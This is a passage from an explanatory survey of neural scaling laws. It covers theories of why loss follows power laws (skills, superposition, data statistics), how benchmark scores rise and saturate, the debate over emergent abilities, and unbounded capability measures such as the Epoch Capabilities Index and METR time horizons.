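Each tenfold rise in the number of skills divides the excess loss by a little over 3. The model learns each skill in a single sudden step, but that step removes only about a/n of the remaining excess. The steps would show on a chart with ten skills, but with a thousand they are far too small to see, and the total loss looks like a smooth power law.

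Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n grows in proportion to N and α = a. For data, they assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. For the rarest skill learned, D·p_n equals that minimum, so n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)) and the exponent for data is β = a/(1+a). With a = 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills takes a hundred times the parameters but a thousand times the data.

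One test of the mechanism used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits is odd or even, and the subtask frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. The average error fell smoothly, but the error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the rarest. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps it predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes.

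The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Plotted by rank on log-log axes, the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, whereas the theory predicts −1.08 from the model family's exponent of 0.083. But the method's error in the slope is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with any a from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's. On most tokens, the loss also fell at several model sizes rather than in one jump. The theory can explain this only if most predictions draw on several skills, and Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

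Later work supports the sudden steps more than the rest of the theory. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss by example and by direction of change in the parameters. This reveals groups of examples that improve together at particular moments in training. The average loss hides these improvements. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law, so the explanation might extend to game-playing systems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although many skills build on others.

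The relation between the two exponents is a sharper test because it doesn't require identifying the skills. Hoffmann's original α of 0.34 predicts a β of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28, and Michaud and colleagues counted this as mild support. The corrected constants fit poorly, since an α of 0.35 predicts a β of 0.26 but the corrected β is 0.37, almost the same as α. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps. This model predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps, which agrees better with published results.

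### Features that share the same dimensions

A further problem arises if the things to be learned are simply tokens, because token frequencies fall roughly as 1/k. This makes a close to 0, so the excess loss should hardly fall at all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation that works even with such frequencies.

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the network, usually a few thousand at most. It represents a feature, or property of the text, as a direction in this m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the model needs directions for more than fifty thousand tokens and for abstract concepts as well. It therefore represents more features than there are dimensions, which is called superposition. The features overlap as a result, so activating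 one slightly activates others.

Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For v directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

(v − m)/(m·(v − 1))

which is close to 1/m when v is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, the limit is 0.00098 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 for a width of 2,000. The loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves it.

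Liu and colleagues checked this in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data, and used a training setting to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skills model. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for very different frequency distributions, and the exponent changed only when a few features were far more common than the others.

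They then examined four families of openly available language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to but somewhat below the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that matching exponents don't identify the mechanism behind the loss of the whole network. A stronger test would change the width or the feature statistics and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

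Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build a complete formula on this account:

L = E + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

Here ℓ is the number of layers. They argue that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which gives the 1/ℓ term. The data term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the signal that drives learning fades as a power law.

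A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. The loss for a given number of parameters N is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, so N ∝ m³. The error from limited model size falls as 1/m, which is proportional to N^(-1/3), so α = 1/3. With the data exponent β also 1/3, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is 1/6, and ten times the compute removes 32 percent of the excess loss. The corrected Chinchilla constants give 34 percent.

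### Do the exponents depend on the data?

The table compares the predictions with the corrected Chinchilla fit.

| Explanation | Model size, α | Data, β |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function on a d-dimensional manifold | 4/d | 4/d |
| Skills with frequencies k^(−(1+a)) | a | a/(1+a) |
| Superposition, as extended by Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The exponents depend on the data in the manifold and skills theories, but in Liu and Gore's theory different data change only the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Their formula also fits two other sets of models, but in most of these comparisons they fixed the exponents in advance, and they left out runs with too little training. A universal compute exponent of 1/6 is hard to reconcile with the 0.091 that Bu and colleagues found, unless the difference comes from how they estimated the floor.

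Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 randomly linked points and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Although nothing in these data follows a power law, the loss did, with an exponent of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fit the results much better than an exponential. Power-law frequencies are therefore not necessary for power-law loss, although they may still be the cause in language. They also trained transformers on progressively simplified versions of language. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, but the exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, which is evidence against fully fixed exponents.

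*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that data matter. A model can use a word j tokens back only if the correlation at that distance exceeds the sampling noise in its training text. The noise falls as D^(−1/2) and the correlation as j^(−u), so the usable context grows as D^(1/(2u)). With j earlier tokens as context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its limit by an amount that falls as j^(−v). The excess loss should therefore fall as D^(−v/(2u)).

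Cagnetta and colleagues measured u = 0.88 and v = 0.325 for TinyStories, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of models they trained. They adjusted no constants to fit those curves, although they needed trained models to estimate v. No other theory here has predicted an exponent for real language this precisely, but the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens.

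Liu and Gore suggest that both results could be right. They propose that the exponent depends on the data early in training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and approaches 1/3 later, when predictions are more concentrated. If so, their theory is the better guide to large, well-trained models. Nobody has yet confirmed this by tracking the change from one regime to the other.

### Where the trend could bend or end

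In the manifold theory, the power law covers a range of model sizes that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension d. Language has a high d, so the trend should last over many orders of magnitude, until the loss reaches its floor or the data run out. It could bend earlier if the manifold is thin in some directions, like a pancake, as Sharma and Kaplan suggest it may be. A large enough model would then have to resolve those directions too, which would raise d and slow further progress.

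In the superposition account, the 1/m term lasts as long as features greatly outnumber dimensions. Liu and colleagues nevertheless think width is approaching its practical limits, because widening models has become an inefficient way to lower the loss. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. Liu and Gore expect most near-term improvements to change the constants but not the exponents. They cite Muon, a newer training algorithm that appears to speed up learning by a constant factor. A different type of network might still have better exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues point to artificial languages on which convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, learn from less data than their theory suggests.

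In the skills model, the excess loss follows a power law for as long as the skill frequencies do, and its curve bends wherever they depart from one. If the list of skills is finite, the excess loss drops faster than a power law as the AI model nears the end of the list. The skills model also implies that small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. In the worked example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 skills lowers the loss by less than 0.02, but the AI model would go from failing to passing a test that depends on one of those 9,000 new skills.

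## How benchmark scores rise and level off

Loss can fall smoothly while a test score stays nearly flat, jumps or levels off, because most scores have a lower and an upper limit. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25 percent, and no model can get more than 100 percent.

### The S-shaped curve

A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has a level of training compute at which models begin to answer it correctly, and suppose most of these levels lie near a middle value on a logarithmic scale. As compute grows, the score creeps up while models can answer only the easiest questions, climbs quickly through the middle, and slows when only the hardest ones remain. The result is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

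S(C) = S_min + (S_max − S_min) / (1 + e^(−k·(log₁₀ C − m)))

- S_min is the score from guessing.
- S_max is the ceiling, which lies below 100 percent if some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer.
- m is the midpoint, the value of log₁₀ C at which the score is halfway between the two.
- k sets how steep the climb is.

For an invented test with S_min = 25, S_max = 100, m = 24 and k = 2, the scores are:

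| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 26.3 | 33.9 | 62.5 | 91.1 | 98.7 |

A tenfold rise in compute adds 29 points in the middle of the curve and fewer than 8 at either end. If compute grows fivefold a year, the score goes from 34 to 91 percent in under three years and then nearly stops rising. It levels off because of the test, and the models may still be improving at the same rate. Researchers respond by writing harder tests or combining many tests into one index.

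### Predicting scores through the loss

Developers often forecast a score in two stages. They fit a power law from compute to loss, then a sigmoid from loss L to accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the ceiling, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and the ceiling. The loss can be measured on general text or, as in Meta's forecasts for Llama 3, on the benchmark's correct answers.

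The second stage works well when the training data stay the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 test sets, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, even though some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases.

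Such forecasts can be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted both stages separately for each of 17 tasks and combined the results to forecast CORE, an average score over 22 tasks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.384 and the measured score was 0.387.

A change in architecture or data can alter the relationship between loss and score. The looped transformers in *SMELT* (2026), which pass their input through the same layers several times, score higher than a sigmoid fitted to 96 baseline models predicts from their loss. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that, among three configurations tried in the second stage of training, those with lower loss had worse scores. The developers suspect that the training data no longer resembled the tests. Loss on general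 text also predicts scores poorly across unrelated models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores on hard reasoning tests (1 would mean the same order).

Even when both stages hold, their errors combine. Suppose a test has scores from 25 to 100 percent and a steepness of k = 20 per unit of loss, so that most of the rise happens as the loss falls by 0.3. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by almost 4 points. At a loss of 2, that loss error is half a percent, about the same as in the best loss forecasts described earlier. Any error in the fitted sigmoid adds to the error in the predicted score.

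### Predicting scores directly from compute

The alternative is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They first corrected each score for guessing:

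Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then found that, at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, the logarithm of Q follows a power law in compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α, or equivalently Q = e^(−A/C^α)

A and α vary by benchmark. If α is 0.30, each tenfold rise in compute halves −ln Q, and Q might rise from 2 percent to 14, 37, 61, 78 and then 88 percent. This curve is also S-shaped, but it is lopsided. It is steepest at 37 percent, whereas the ordinary sigmoid is steepest at 50, and it approaches 100 percent slowly. Near the top, 1 − Q is almost equal to A/C^α, so the remaining errors fall as a power law.

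Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. In their comparison, the direct law had an average error of 2.0 percent of the score, while the two-stage method had 6.4 percent with a sigmoid as its second stage and 6.7 percent with a straight line. They attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two stages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the two-stage sigmoid fitted the smaller runs better than a broken power law in compute did, but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

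The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because elsewhere in the same paper the direct law has an average error of 4.7 percent. The errors range from 0.6 percent on SciQ, another science test, to 13 percent on a programming test. A factor of 6.7 is also little more than one year's growth in frontier training compute.

The direct law also has conditions of its own. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they found that each task needs a minimum amount of compute before extrapolation becomes reliable. When they trained on web text alone, eight benchmarks still followed the law, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and code. To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, they borrowed the shape of Hoffmann's formula without its floor:

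−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version had an average error of 6.4 percent on held-out runs. It has no floor, on the assumption that a perfect model would get every question right, but there is also a variant for benchmarks with faulty questions.

### What score a compute budget can buy

Observational studies use existing models from many developers, which differ in data and post-training, whereas controlled experiments use one training recipe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested 2,400 more, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. Models with similar compute had very different scores, so an average curve would be a poor guide to what a good developer could achieve. They therefore estimated the 98th percentile of scores for a given amount of pre-training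 compute, which only 2 percent of models exceed.

They modelled this boundary as a sigmoid in log compute that can rise but never fall. To place the curve near the top of the data, they penalised a prediction that was too low 49 times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount. The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

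| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score (%) | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8 | some drift |
| BBH | hard reasoning tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0 | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56.3 | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest problems in a set from mathematics contests | 53.9 | rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5 | stable |
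| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4 | stable |

To test stability, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This test is lenient, because even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a stricter measure, which also counts how far scores lie from the boundary, the sigmoid's error was about 21 percent lower than the flat line's. The periods were also short, and the tests covered only the range of compute that both periods shared. The 2,400 additional models, many released after the leaderboard closed, provide better evidence. On most tasks, their best scores stayed below the old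 boundary.

Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the attainable score as a function of model size and release date. Between the earliest and latest dates, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Models that had only been pre-trained already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge. They scored far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training made much more difference there. A curve of score against pre-training compute can therefore stay the same for one ability while it shifts quickly for another.

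Leaked test questions could also push a boundary up. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used scores on an older mathematics test to predict 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a contest for secondary-school students. Models released after the contest did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some scores stay at chance over a wide range of compute and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The survey lists dozens of cases. GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and four- and five-digit numbers at about 3 × 10^23. On Word in Context, which tests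 whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers thought the network's design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, then

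accuracy ≈ p^L

The table applies the formula to a task of 30 steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 30 steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

On a task with many steps, raising step accuracy from 90 to 99 percent takes a model from almost certain failure to success three times out of four. The number of wrong steps falls steadily, so a score that gives partial credit shows no jump. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in 800 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

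The formula also yields the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted. If ℓ is the loss per step on the correct answer, then p = e^(−ℓ) and −ln(accuracy) = L·ℓ. If ℓ falls with compute as a/C^α, then −ln(accuracy) = L·a/C^α, which is their law with A = L·a. With α = 0.30, a task with twice as many steps needs about ten times the compute for the same success rate. The number of steps can be only part of the explanation, since the law also fits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice.

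Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped, but when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

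Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved while accuracy stayed near chance. They replied that all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain jumps on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer, and that the loss did not show at what scale accuracy would jump.

Later replies reported jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. In experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on four tests (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics word problems) stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to climb. On the two exams, the probability the models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score gave less clear evidence, because it also improved somewhat before the threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*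 (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the variety of words the models used.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly agrees with each side. They trained hundreds of copies of small transformers on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by loss, so the scoring rule did not create them.

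As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model at each size could see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck. No copy with fewer than three layers succeeded, but this threshold was well below the size at which most copies succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture with 10 percent MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored near zero. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies learned the format.

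All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the published jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all of them, and it doesn't make the jumps easy to forecast. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) used smaller models' results to predict how larger ones would do on each step of a problem. The predictions succeeded for every intermediate step but failed for the last, which was a simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. The discrete-skills model allows for both sudden and smooth improvement, since it has sudden gains on single skills and a smooth average across them.

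### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Scores on many tasks don't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved along the smooth trend that the usual formula assumes. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret or rose suddenly. The 39 percent is a strict count because it leaves out sigmoids, which were classed as sudden improvements but which a forecaster could fit once the climb had begun.

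Scores on the same task can also follow different patterns in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, which collection looked better for a conversation test depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

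Some irregularities have simple causes. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks with small training runs, and scores on eight rose clearly with compute. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was still 50.8 percent at 10^20 FLOP, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell. Scores on the eleventh, COPA, rose, but it has only 100 questions, so a single score has a standard error of 4.8 points. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 7.7 percent of benchmark problems, and traced this to misleading prompts rather than a lack of ability. In one of the artificial tasks studied by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size only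 because fewer copies succeeded, while the successful copies kept improving.

These results don't contradict the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues found that scores were predictable on popular benchmarks, with one training recipe and in runs that were clearly above chance. It is a mistake to assume, without checking, that scores on a new task will behave the same way.

### Learning the curve from data

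If no formula suits every task, a forecaster can let a neural network learn the possible shapes of score curves. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small transformer on the histories of 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. The transformer predicts the later scores of a new run from the scores in the first fifth of training and the probability that the model being trained gives to each of 256,000 tokens.

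The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoids fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. But the sigmoids did not use the new run's own early scores. A version of the network that received only those scores, with no information about loss, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from the additional information and not from dropping the formula.

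The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and its 80 percent intervals contained 78 percent of the actual scores. Given the start of two runs, it predicted which would end with the higher score 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the sigmoids. It was trained on runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters, but it also worked on models of up to 12 billion and on tasks it had never seen. However, it needs the beginning of the run it is forecasting, so it can't predict the score of a model ten times larger before training starts. Hu and colleagues have tested it only on tasks with fixed answer choices.

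### Extrapolating from the flat part

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still scores near chance. Far below the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

S ≈ S_min + (S_max − S_min)·e^(−k·m)·e^(k·log₁₀ C)

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product (S_max − S_min)·e^(−k·m). A low ceiling with an early midpoint gives the same values as a high ceiling with a late one, so even perfect data from this region could hardly distinguish the two cases. The steepness k can be estimated in principle, but only from differences smaller than the noise. The table compares two invented tests, both with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 100 percent.

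| Training compute (FLOP) | Steep curve (k = 2, m = 24) | Gentle curve (k = 1, m = 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| 10^22 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 10^24 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 10^25 | 91.1% | 45.2% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 25 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so results up to 10^22 FLOP can't distinguish the two curves. Distinguishing them at 10^21 FLOP would take roughly 75,000 questions. By 10^24 FLOP, however, the curves are almost 29 points apart. A forecaster with only the early data could just as reasonably conclude that the score will never rise.

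Forecasts of benchmark scores improve with more questions and with measures that register progress before a model can solve the task. Patel and colleagues have the model read an expert's solution and record, at each token, the probability it assigned to the expert's choice, the rank of that choice among its predictions, and its uncertainty. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the solution so far. A weighted combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81 to their actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Over an 18-fold range of compute within training runs, forecasts using these measures had roughly half the error of forecasts using loss or compute.

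## Capability scales without a ceiling

Forecasters use scales with no upper limit to track progress past the ceiling of any one benchmark. Two such scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Below, C stands for capability and F for training compute in FLOP.

### One scale from many benchmarks

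Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C = D scores 50 percent.
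- α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. It is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

All three are unknown, so a fitting program adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19 percent of the possible pairs. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their tests. To keep enough links, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

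The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. On an invented test with D = 2 and α = 4, the predicted scores would be 17 and 93 percent.

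The published ECI uses the same method with a different zero point and unit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 166 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 151.

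C has no upper limit, but estimating it requires benchmarks that some models partly solve. On the newest and hardest benchmarks, nearly all scores lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

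A single number also hides specialisation. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, but Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software and worse on one that involves images. Lee reports a similar split at the top of the index. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with a sub-score of 170, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. A high score doesn't guarantee competent work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

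### What compute adds to the index

Because the index contains no information about compute, researchers can test how it depends on compute without circular reasoning. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta models, with four models in each. The members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. Within each family, capability followed a log-linear relation:

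C = k·ln F + b

Here b reflects the quality of the training methods, and k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The average is 0.168 for each increase in compute by a factor of e (about 2.7). Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore adds about 0.27 a year. Frontier models have gained 0.55 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so compute accounts for about half the rise. Better algorithms account for most of the rest.

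We can convert the Llama slope to published ECI points by comparing how fast frontier models improved on each scale. They have gained about 14 points a year on the published scale since September 2024. On the 2025 scale they gained 0.55 a year over the whole period, or 0.69 a year after the April 2024 break in the trend that Ho and colleagues found. One unit on the 2025 scale is therefore worth roughly 20 to 25 published points, and the Llama slope is about 4 points per natural-log unit of compute, or 8 to 10 points for ten times the compute.

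A cruder calculation, dividing the 14 points by the annual growth in compute, gives 8.7 points per natural-log unit, or 20 per tenfold rise. However, it attributes all the gains from better algorithms to compute. A slope of about 6.5 points per natural-log unit, or 15 per tenfold rise, is roughly midway between the two estimates. It is a reasonable central value only if newer models gain more from compute than the Llama families did, and twelve Llama models are too few to establish whether they do.

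The break is weak evidence of faster progress. Growth nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. But Ho and colleagues' detection method also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on simulated data that had none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic accelerated 1.9-fold from October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

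### Capability in human working time

An ECI score of 166 doesn't tell a reader what a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because its unit is the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
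2. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools such as a code editor, and a program scores the result.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In METR's main method the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task of t minutes, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Setting p to 0.5 makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). For p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, and the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b). With b = 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes.

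The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks at the horizon length, and results vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task also has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

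### Horizons and doubling times in 2026

The table gives METR's estimates on the 228-task set it introduced in January. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
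| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

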